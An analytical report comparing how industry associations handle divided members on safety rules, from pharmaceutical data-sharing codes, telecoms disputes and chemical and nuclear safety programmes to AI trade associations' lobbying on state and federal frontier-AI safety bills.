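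A later EFPIA survey, conducted in 2020, covered 35 companies. All but one shared patient-level data, and 18 went beyond the principles by publishing synopses for drugs that no country had approved. Only about half met the requirement to disclose who sat on their review boards. The companies reported their own compliance, and the published figures include changes that some agreed to make after EFPIA contacted them about shortfalls.

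By then EFPIA described following the principles as a condition of membership, a stricter answer than it had given Goldacre and colleagues. Following up with companies that fall short is some form of enforcement, and the survey led several of those companies to change their policies.

A company can follow the principles closely and still withhold important data. Modi and colleagues credit PhRMA and EFPIA members with doing more than universities do and more than the law requires. But they also cite *Audit of Data Sharing by Pharmaceutical Companies for Anticancer Medicines*, which examined 304 trials supporting 115 cancer drugs from 49 companies that the FDA approved over ten years. Researchers could not request patient-level data from more than half of those trials. Companies often excluded a trial because they were still following its patients, or because only one of the US and EU regulators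 had approved the drug. The second reason comes from the joint principles, which cover drugs approved in both places.

EFPIA and PhRMA published a revised version of their *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* in June 2023. They still did not require members to publish full study reports, but a company could now publish technical results instead of a synopsis. They also relaxed the requirement that each company set up its own review board, because many companies had begun to share data through joint platforms with a common board. This change was reasonable, since a shared board may well be more independent than a company's own. But it also shows that associations can raise compliance by rewriting a commitment to match what members already do.

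### Above the weakest member, below the strongest

The joint principles seem to have been somewhat stricter than the weakest member's practice in 2013. Pfizer had to review its policies, and three years later some PhRMA members' written policies still did not meet even the older commitments. However, the principles allowed companies to withhold full study reports, so even a company like AbbVie, which objected to releasing them, could sign.

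The text was clearly weaker than GSK's promise, but that alone does not make it dilution. GSK and Roche are only two companies, and Roche's behaviour over Tamiflu leaves doubt about how much it would have accepted in practice. If most members preferred to publish synopses, the associations represented them accurately.

Bargaining theory may explain why a reluctant member would agree to do more than it was already doing. In the five-member example, member 2 accepted a code of up to 4 because the alternative was no code. In 2013 the alternative was a strict European law. A company that wanted to disclose very little could still prefer a moderate voluntary code if it thought the code might prevent that law. Castellani said that every member had committed to the principles, which is consistent with a unanimity rule but also with a vote whose losing members went along with the result.

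GSK had little reason to block the principles. The principles explicitly allowed companies to do more, so GSK could keep its own plans, and its rivals would have to disclose at least something. Its February announcement was a promise about its own trials and did not call for a law. GSK also had a reputation to repair after the Avandia case. It cared enough about openness to spend money on it, but that does not mean it wanted regulators to impose the same rules on everyone.

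### Sprint and the wireless association

The American dispute over net neutrality was about whether internet providers may block or slow some traffic, or charge websites for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules against these practices in 2010, but a court struck down most of them in January 2014 because they lacked a proper legal basis. One solution was to classify internet access under Title II of the Communications Act, which governs telephone companies. Title II gives the FCC wide powers, including some over prices, although it can choose not to use most of them (known as forbearance).

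CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, opposed Title II, arguing that it would harm investment. All four national carriers, including Sprint, were members. On 15 January 2015, Sprint's chief technology officer, Stephen Bye, wrote to the FCC's chairman that a light version of Title II would not harm investment in mobile broadband. Bye pointed out that mobile phone calls had flourished under Title II while the FCC refrained from applying many of its provisions. Fierce Network described Sprint's position as a split with CTIA and much of the industry.

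Supporters of the rules made the letter sound more enthusiastic than it was. The technology association CCIA put "Strong Support" in the headline of its press release, *Sprint to FCC* (2015), and the campaign group Free Press titled its own release *Sprint Supports Title II, Too* (2015). But Sprint was willing to accept Title II, the stricter option, and was not asking for it. Bye had written that Sprint would keep investing under Title II, under the weaker Section 706, "or some other light touch regulatory regime", provided that carriers could still manage their networks and offer different products.

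Sprint belonged to CCIA as well, and CCIA supported Title II. Its dues were therefore helping to pay for lobbying on both sides.

The disagreement sharpened in February. *Sprint Calls AT&T, Verizon's Bluff on Telecom Investment* (Zeman, 2015) reports that Bye dismissed the two largest carriers' warnings about investment and predicted that they would keep building their networks anyway. The FCC adopted the rules under Title II on 26 February. CTIA, several other associations and AT&T sued in April, but Sprint did not. An appeals court upheld the rules in June 2016, and the FCC repealed them at the end of 2017 after a change of government.

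CTIA evidently did not need Sprint's consent to sue. If it had required unanimity for each new step, Sprint could have stopped the lawsuit. But CTIA already opposed Title II before Sprint's letter, so it may not have needed a new decision. Sprint also may not have tried to stop the lawsuit, since it had less at stake than a carrier that considered the rules a serious threat.

This case doesn't show whether the largest or the weakest members shaped CTIA's position, because AT&T and Verizon were the biggest carriers and also among the strongest opponents of Title II. CTIA would probably have taken the same position whether it followed its largest members, the majority or whichever member wanted the least regulation.

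CTIA's warnings may have gone further than its members' expectations. Free Press noted that executives of several phone and cable companies had said Title II would not affect their investment plans. Free Press was campaigning for the rules, so it had reason to collect such remarks. Still, the gap resembles the one between the associations' forecasts for REACH and what individual companies expected.

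### Two associations in Europe

European telecoms companies have dealt with their biggest disagreement by forming separate associations. Most countries once had a state telephone monopoly, and the company that inherited its network usually still owns many of the lines into people's homes. Newer companies often need to rent those lines. Regulators can force the owner to give them access and can limit what it charges.

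The European Telecommunications Network Operators' Association (ETNO) speaks mainly for former monopolies such as Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica. The European Competitive Telecommunications Association (ECTA) represents newer entrants. ETNO generally argues that heavy access rules discourage companies from building new networks, because competitors can use those networks without sharing the risk. ECTA argues that without such rules the former monopolies would drive out their rivals.

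Both can make specific demands about access because their members largely agree. A single association for all these companies would have to avoid the subject, publish something vague or overrule a large share of its members. CTIA could oppose Title II despite Sprint's letter because Sprint was the only national carrier to disagree so openly, and its disagreement was mild. An association evenly split on whether its members must open their networks to each other would find it much harder to take a side.

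Separate associations also make disagreement visible. A legislator who hears opposite advice from ETNO and ECTA knows that the industry is divided and roughly which companies are on each side. A legislator who heard only from CTIA and didn't know about Sprint's letter might have assumed that all wireless carriers expected Title II to damage investment.

Splitting an association removes one source of conflict but leaves others. Orange, for example, owns the old national network in France but has competed with former monopolies elsewhere, so it can have different interests in different countries. ETNO can also say little about any subject on which the former monopolies themselves disagree.

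### Why one association moved and the other did not

The drug companies disagreed about how much information to make public, which affects patients' safety as well as profits. The telecoms disputes were mainly commercial. Net neutrality matters to internet users, but Sprint and CTIA argued about investment, and ETNO and ECTA argue about who pays whom for access to a network. These cases help explain how associations handle divided members, but they provide little evidence on whether associations weaken safety rules.

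GSK and Sprint both dissented publicly, which was unusual in each industry. GSK did so by announcing what it would publish, and Sprint by announcing that it would keep investing. Such statements are awkward for an association because a company knows its own business and is hard to dismiss as a campaigner. PhRMA avoided the problem in February 2013 by attacking Goldacre and the BMJ without mentioning GSK.

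PhRMA and EFPIA changed their positions within months. GSK may have influenced them, since their plan for patient-level data resembled its own, but they also faced an EU law, a regulator with its own proposal and a popular campaign. Nobody can tell how much they would have changed if GSK had stayed quiet. CTIA was also under pressure from regulators and campaigners, but it went to court and did not change its position.

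The kind of decision each association faced probably mattered as well. PhRMA and EFPIA could write a minimum standard that let GSK publish everything and AbbVie publish little more than synopses. CTIA had to support the use of Title II, oppose it or say nothing, and no wording could have satisfied both Sprint and AT&T. PhRMA and EFPIA acted more like CTIA on the European clinical trials law, where drug companies would all have to follow the same rules, and lobbied for less disclosure than GSK had already promised.

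## What industry safety codes did to members' conduct

The audits of drug companies compared members' policies with the text of a joint promise. They could not show whether PhRMA membership changed what a company did, because that requires a comparison with similar companies outside the association. The American chemical industry has many companies outside its association, and its larger plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. Researchers could therefore compare firms that adopted the industry's safety code with firms that did not.

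### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so accidents at one company hurt the reputations of careful companies too. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it.

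The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to how customers handle chemicals. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that it required certain actions but set no targets for results. Companies had to keep reducing waste and emissions, for example, but each chose by how much, and a programme to use less office paper could have counted.

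Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature. No outsider had to check the results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Even the weakest member could sign such a code without asking for changes to the text.

Codes without penalties are vulnerable to adverse selection, in which the firms with the worst records join because they have the most to gain from looking respectable. After an accident, a member could argue in court that it had followed the industry's accepted practice. If nobody checks compliance, it gets this protection without improving.

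Free riding, which Olson described in lobbying, is also a problem for an industry's shared reputation, and it tempts both good and bad firms. A company can stay outside the association, or join and do little, and still benefit from other firms' emission cuts.

Some researchers thought social pressure could overcome both problems. Chief executives might be embarrassed to report poor progress to their peers, and members could teach each other cheaper ways to reduce pollution.

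### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these ideas with emissions reports from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care at any one time. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

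Dirtier firms were more likely to join. In 1990, members tended to pollute more than other firms of their size in the same branch, and to work in dirtier branches. Large and well-known firms also joined more often. The higher pollution among members looks like adverse selection, but dirty firms may have joined because they had the most to learn, or members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members did.

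Once in the programme, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Neither method showed any benefit from membership.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. Non-members' yearly cuts in toxicity-weighted emissions became about 11 percentage points larger after 1990, while members' cuts grew by about 2 points. They suggest that the code may have helped by directing outside pressure towards non-members. If so, it improved non-members' conduct more than members'.

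In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. These changes may have been good reason to expect better results in future, but the reply did not address the findings about the 1990s.

Members' slower progress might simply reflect which firms chose to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for facts about a company that would make it more likely to join but would not affect emissions at the plant they were studying. For example, Dow might join because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana would then also come under Responsible Care, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

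Their data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Emissions at all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of this size would cancel nearly four years of that decline.

This is the best evidence that membership can make a firm behave worse than it would have outside the association. A firm might relax, for instance, if membership protected it from criticism. But the estimate is sensitive to the data and method. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of its calculations, but increases of 7–9% in some. The method also assumes that installing cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper for a company to clean up its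 others. The safer conclusion is that Responsible Care did not reduce its members' emissions.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The code may have done more for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents that killed at least one worker or hospitalized at least three. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members tended to run more hazardous plants. After correcting for this and for firms' decisions to join, they estimated that the code reduced accidents at members' plants by 69%, to 1.32 per 100 plants each year from the 4.31 expected without it.

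A code could plausibly prevent accidents but not pollution because managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Reducing emissions often requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals were not regulated, so a company might get little in return.

However, the 69% figure is hard to trust. It is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. The same method also gives an impossible result. It estimates that without the code, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all types per 100 plants, but 6.70 accidents of just the types most closely related to the code.

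In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) ran a similar calculation for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the code may have worked mainly in its early years, or that non-members later caught up. A third possibility is that the early benefit was smaller than the first study estimated.

### Outside certification

Outsiders found it hard to learn what members were doing. In 1998, a campaign group asked Responsible Care plants for information that the code required them to share. Only a quarter were willing and able to provide it, according to Li and colleagues. By then, members could volunteer for a review of their management systems, but industry managers sat on the review teams and the reviewed company decided who could see the report.

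A 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) cites an estimate that by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the code's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The association made independent certification compulsory from 2005 and required members to complete their first audits by the end of 2007.

This should have made it harder to join and do nothing, but in the published version of their study, Vidovic and colleagues (2019) found no measurable effect on emissions. They compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li and colleagues used the same approach for accidents at 1,460 plants and found no significant effect either.

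The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing, since a company could pass by having a management system and demonstrating progress, without reaching any particular level of emissions. The change may also have been smaller than it sounds, because about half the members had already volunteered for the earlier reviews by 2000.

### A code with expulsions

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and resell chemicals, enforced its code more strictly. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, reports that the association suspended several companies that missed its first deadline in 1992, and expelled three in 1995 for refusing to take part in an outside review of their policies. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by an independent firm, and later expelled nine companies that refused them.

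The distributors had a commercial reason to accept an audit. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how their distributors handled chemicals, so a distributor could face a separate inspection from each supplier, and one audit that satisfied them all was less trouble. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large companies impose them on the firms they trade with, because they can stop doing business with a firm that doesn't comply.

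This was also one of the few areas where Responsible Care clearly changed what members did. All 16 mid-sized chemical companies in a study Nash describes had begun to demand more from their distributors. The effect inside their own plants varied widely. Some companies said the code had changed how they thought about safety, while others had done little more than write down their existing practices.

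When an association expels a company, its code no longer covers that company, as with member 2's departure in the five-member example, although suppliers may refuse to sell to the expelled company. Responsible Care had a milder form of this problem. In 1996 the association began giving the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board, and some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. Nash had no data on whether the distributors' stricter code made them safer.

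### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power is the usual example of a safety code that worked. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) includes experienced staff from other nuclear companies on its inspection teams, and they are harder to mislead than outsiders. The institute rates each plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives. The head of a company with a poorly rated plant then has to face others whose businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident. Insurers also use the ratings to set premiums, so a poor rating costs the company money.

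Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this as a surprising success for self-regulation. As the title suggests, the companies depended on one another's safety, because another serious accident could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country, including the best-run ones.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to close, stood behind INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. They also quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown order as well as embarrassment.

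POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by an American watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and left companies to regulate themselves. If the official was right, INPO may have been doing some of the NRC's work as well as adding to it. But the NRC could still shut a plant, and companies could not be sure that it wouldn't.

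Safety improved. American reactors averaged several unplanned automatic shutdowns each per year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the 2000s. The Project On Government Oversight quotes a warning that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission saw about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years, but no American power reactor had one in that time.

In 2010, INPO's president and its former chairman told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that self-regulation had transformed the nuclear industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. They knew the programme well but had an interest in crediting it.

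The data cannot show how much credit INPO deserves, because every company that ran a nuclear plant joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some troubled plants closed. Companies also had a commercial motive, since a reactor earns nothing while shut down.

The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and without data on non-members, it would have been easy to credit Responsible Care with the decline. Some of the improvement attributed to INPO might also have happened without it, although its methods give more reason to think it made a difference.

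### Why the codes differed

The table compares Responsible Care before compulsory certification with the two stricter programmes.

| | Responsible Care, 1990s | Chemical distributors, from 1998 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with optional outside review | Compulsory audits by an independent firm | Inspections by teams that include staff from other companies |
| Consequence of a poor result | Pressure from the association and other members | A year to fix the problems, then a second audit at the company's expense | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums and possible referral to the NRC |
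| Power to exclude or close | No expulsions | Expulsion, and suppliers could stop trading | The NRC could close the plant |
| Evidence of results | No cut in emissions, perhaps fewer accidents at first | No data on safety | Large improvement, but no comparison group |

Inspection alone does not seem to be enough. Responsible Care added independent auditors in 2005 without any measurable benefit. INPO's inspectors looked at how people actually ran a plant, and a bad report had consequences. The distributors' association had also begun to offer some manufacturers a more detailed inspection, which would describe how a distributor's workers unloaded dangerous chemicals from a truck. An ordinary audit would confirm only that the distributor had a written procedure for doing so.

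Each industry had suffered for one company's accident, so shared damage does not explain the difference by itself either. But the chemical industry had about 1,500 firms, most of them outside the association, so a small producer could reasonably assume that its own behaviour would hardly affect the industry's reputation. There were far fewer nuclear companies, and each could see that its own plant might cause the next crisis.

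A shared reputation can also lead an association to improve the industry's image instead of its members' conduct. King and Lenox note that a chemical association can protect its members this way without reducing pollution. Nuclear companies could have advertised too, but that would not have helped much after another meltdown.

Competition was also weaker in nuclear power than in the chemical industry. Many electricity companies had local monopolies, with prices set by state regulators, so spending more on safety did not usually mean losing customers to a cheaper rival. A chemical company that spent more than its competitors could lose customers to them. INPO's methods might therefore have achieved less in the chemical industry, even with the same inspectors and ratings.

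Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, and a firm can escape an association's penalties by resigning. A regulator has neither problem. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, argues that effective programmes need impartial checks and either the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups. The oil spill commission similarly wanted the oil industry to create a body like INPO as a supplement to government regulation, according to Morse's summary, *BP Deepwater Horizon*.

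## AI trade associations and their members on safety laws

When state legislators began writing AI safety bills in 2024, no regulator backed frontier developers' safety frameworks the way the NRC backs INPO. Most of the bills would have required developers to publish a framework and follow it, which the leading companies were increasingly doing anyway. Trade associations opposed nearly all of the bills. Whether this was dilution depends on what their members wanted, which letters, testimony and official registers at least partly show.

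### Positions on record

The table covers five state bills, a proposed federal ban on state AI laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. A dash means these records contain no public position. The company may have had no view or may have lobbied in private. CTA is the Consumer Technology Association, and SIIA is the Software & Information Industry Association.

| Proposal | Associations | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
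|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed | Leaned towards support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Registered concerns | – |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | BSA, CTA and Chamber of Progress opposed; CCIA and TechNet opposed unless amended | Supported | Opposed | – | Mild approval after it passed the legislature | – |
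| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | CCIA, AI Alliance and Tech:NYC opposed | Its policy head criticised it | – | – | – | – |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | – | Backed a rival bill | Supported | – | – | – |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed; TechNet criticised the audits | Supported | Supported | – | – | – |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | ITI, TechNet, SIIA, NetChoice and CTA supported | Opposed | Supported preemption | Supported | Supported | Its lobbyists reportedly supported it |
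| EU rules for general-purpose models | – | – | Lobbied against | Lobbied against | Lobbied against | Lobbied against |

An association can only dilute the views of companies that belong to it. Anthropic joined TechNet on 6 June 2024, according to TechNet. TechNet's announcement that OpenAI had joined is undated but seems slightly older. BSA's members in August 2025 included Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. The frontier developers known to belong to CCIA are Amazon, Google and Meta, although the lists naming them date from 2025 and 2026.

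TechNet is therefore the only association known to have opposed one of these state bills while Anthropic was a member. The other associations' opposition did not misrepresent Anthropic.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess whether such a model could cause mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage, keep the ability to shut it down, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable.

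Chamber of Progress (2024) told a state Senate committee in March that SB 1047 would "limit competition and slow innovation". In May, a coalition argued in SIIA's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that the federal government was already dealing with the issue.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected more specifically to how the bill exempted models without hazardous capabilities. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that a model qualified, but had to do so before training the model, when there was nothing to test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found this confusing. It made the bill stricter by abolishing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess the risks. It also narrowed the shutdown duty, another of CalChamber's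 complaints, to exclude modified copies that the developer did not control. But it tightened the rules on outside audits, making them compulsory from 2028, where the earlier text had only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors.

Anthropic also asked for changes, registering its position as "support if amended". TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that the revised bill dropped a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division. Researchers who spent less than $10 million adapting an open model would no longer count as its developers. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

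The other developers were less favourable to the bill. OpenAI opposed it and, according to Ghaffary (2024), had registered lobbyists working on it. Google and Meta said the bill reflected a fundamental misunderstanding of the industry, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*.

Fourteen organisations, including CCIA and TechNet, signed the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a final appeal for a veto. They objected to holding developers liable for models that others had modified, and to requiring cloud providers to collect customers' personal information. They also opposed defining the most dangerous models by computing power and cost, because a cheaper model could do just as much harm.

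They exaggerated when they said the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees". They also quoted its actual standard, "reasonable care", which requires much less than a guarantee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

TechNet probably did not dilute its members' position, even though it asked for the veto three months after Anthropic joined and about two weeks after Anthropic's letter to the governor. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Google, which had a seat on TechNet's Executive Council by 2026 and may have been a member at the time of the veto request. TechNet would have opposed the bill whether it followed most of its frontier developers, the most opposed one or the largest. CCIA had even less support for the bill to dilute, since Google and Meta both had objections and none of its members is known to have supported it.

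The other signatories included associations of advertisers and land title companies. Hardly any of their members could have trained a $100 million model, so the bill's direct duties would not have applied to them. The associations may have signed because they feared losing access to new models, a risk raised in the letter, or because adding a name takes very little effort.

### SB 53

In the same letter, the associations offered to support milder legislation the next year, perhaps based on new federal safety standards. SB 53, which followed in 2025, was much milder. It was based on a report by experts Newsom had appointed after his veto. The bill required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but it did not specify how safe a model had to be.

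CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber still opposed California's SB 53 unless amended, though they thanked its author for improving it. BSA, CTA and Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The official register in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists Anthropic as a supporter and does not list Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI on either side. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

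Comparing TechNet with CCIA gives some idea of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic belonged to TechNet but is not known to have belonged to CCIA. If its membership had softened TechNet's position, TechNet should have been more favourable to the bill than CCIA, but the two signed the same letter.

BSA took a harder line, which matches OpenAI's opposition. But most of the 40 members listed in BSA's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) sell business software and would never train a model large enough for the bill to cover. BSA may have followed the few members the bill affected, as leaders of European umbrella groups said they did on issues that interested only a few. Its staff may also have applied a general position, since BSA argued that laws should regulate high-risk uses of AI and not the underlying models. That argument suits a company that sells software built on other firms' models only if the law does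 not put the burden on companies that use those models.

In one of their objections, CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber argued for a broader bill that would cover any model with dangerous capabilities, whatever the size of its developer. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The change would have suited the associations' largest members because their smaller rivals would have had to follow the same rules, but it could also have improved safety.

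Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill, since a company that already pays for safety and disclosure programmes benefits when its competitors have to pay for them too. It told the committee that SB 53 would formalise what it already did, and that without such a law, developers might cut back these programmes to compete.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act also required safety frameworks and incident reports, but the version the legislature first passed set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. CCIA, the AI Alliance and Tech:NYC, a New York technology association, opposed it. Tech:NYC's members included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Meta also belonged to the AI Alliance.

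No member of these associations is known to have supported the bill. Anthropic is not a counterexample, since its policy head, Jack Clark, criticised the bill. The silence of Tech:NYC's member companies could mean that they agreed with the association or that they simply let it speak for them.

### Two bills in Illinois

Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in Illinois on who should be held responsible for a catastrophe. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability. None of the main associations has a recorded position on the bill, so a developer can evidently seek a favourable law without an association's help.

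A few weeks later, both companies supported another bill, SB 315. It required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Capitol News Illinois reports that legislators had discussed the bills privately with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies had hired lobbyists in the state capital. OpenAI had opposed California's weaker SB 53 the year before, so an association relying only on its 2025 position would have misjudged its stance on SB 315.

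The associations objected mainly to the audits. On NetChoice's behalf, Bos (2026) told legislators in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the requirement created "an impossible compliance obligation". TechNet's representative told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to Capitol News Illinois. Chamber of Progress also sent a letter against the bill. Its partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

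After the bill passed, CCIA asked the governor to veto it (*SB 315*, 2026). It argued that there were no recognised standards for AI audits, no licensing of auditors and no agency to oversee them. CCIA preferred Virginia's approach of first studying whether independent verification was feasible. BSA had made a similar argument about SB 53's audits, even though those would not have started until 2030.

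This objection has some merit. Responsible Care's compulsory audits had no measurable benefit, perhaps because they covered management systems and not results. SB 315's auditors would likewise check whether a developer complied with its own framework, which could be weak. But few firms will train AI auditors if nobody has to hire them, so waiting for a mature auditing profession could take a very long time. The bill also allowed about a year and a half to prepare.

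TechNet's criticism of SB 315 is the strongest candidate for dilution among these cases. Two of its best-known developer members supported the bill, but TechNet attacked the audit provision that made it stricter than California's and New York's laws. However, Google and Amazon may have agreed with TechNet. According to TechNet, both had executives on its Executive Council in mid-2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. If Google and Amazon disliked the audits, TechNet could have been following its board, its higher-paying members or most of its members. If they had no objection, it was probably following its staff or an old position.

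Nobody outside TechNet knows which members pay the most, but companies' lobbying budgets give a rough idea of what they could afford. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. The three biggest spenders are the three that took no public position on SB 315. This is consistent with associations following their richest members, but those members may have stayed silent because they cared little about the bill.

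CCIA and Chamber of Progress are poor examples of dilution, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have belonged to or funded either group. Whether the two groups represented their members accurately depends largely on the views of Google, Amazon and Meta, which those companies did not state.

### Preemption and the European rules

In 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have preempted state AI laws, meaning that states could not make or enforce their own AI rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* appears to refer to this bill, though it does not name it. The list includes Google, Meta, ITI, TechNet, SIIA, NetChoice and CTA, as well as the Meat Institute and the National Apartment Association, whose members use AI but do not build frontier models.

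Microsoft, OpenAI, CCIA and BSA are not on the list. That does not mean they opposed preemption, since OpenAI and CCIA supported it elsewhere. Anthropic did oppose it. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reports that the company lobbied members of Congress to vote against the bill, which angered White House officials. TechNet was again working against the most safety-minded developer in the debate over a bill, but most of the other developers sided with TechNet. Calling this dilution would mean treating Anthropic's view as the members' view.

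The associations and Anthropic agreed that federal law would be best. BSA wanted "a single, national law", and Anthropic told California's legislators that safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level". They disagreed about the reversion rule, meaning what should happen until Congress acted. A company that blocks a federal safety law may end up with several state laws if states can legislate, but with none if Congress bans state laws without passing its own. Such a ban gives the company much less reason to compromise.

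The ban did not become law, but associations kept asking for preemption. When President Trump published an AI framework in March 2026, a NetChoice official warned against "50 different confusing and conflicting regulatory regimes", according to Lee. The three states that have passed frontier safety laws chose similar rules, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes them as having effectively created a national standard. The rules still differ, notably in the audits that only Illinois requires, so the complaint about conflicting rules has some basis, though it is weaker because so few states have passed such laws and their rules are similar.

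When ITI testified to the Senate in June 2026, Flynn asked Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, more money and a permanent basis in law. ITI did not ask for preemption in that testimony. Associations that oppose safety duties may still support public spending on testing, which costs their members little and could improve outside evaluation.

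OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied directly against the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, but mostly avoided opposing them in public. The European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha persuaded the French and German governments to resist the rules, which became law anyway. An outsider who saw only the companies' public statements and an association's hostile letter might have wrongly concluded that the association was distorting its members' views.

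### Did members give the same reasons?

Anthropic shared some of the associations' objections to AI safety bills, including their complaints about vague duties. BSA pointed out that SB 53's reporting deadline ran from the discovery of an incident, but the bill did not make clear whether a company "discovers" an incident when it first suspects one or when it confirms it. Anthropic had found parts of SB 1047 "concerning or ambiguous", and later criticised that bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". It nonetheless thought the revised bill was probably worth having.

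Members and associations differed more over cost. The associations wrote of heavy burdens but did not estimate what a developer would have to spend. Anthropic argued that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had practices similar to those SB 53 would require. If so, writing a framework should have cost them little. The new costs would come from fines, audits and the legal risk of breaking a promise that had been voluntary. A company could reasonably object to those even if it met every requirement.

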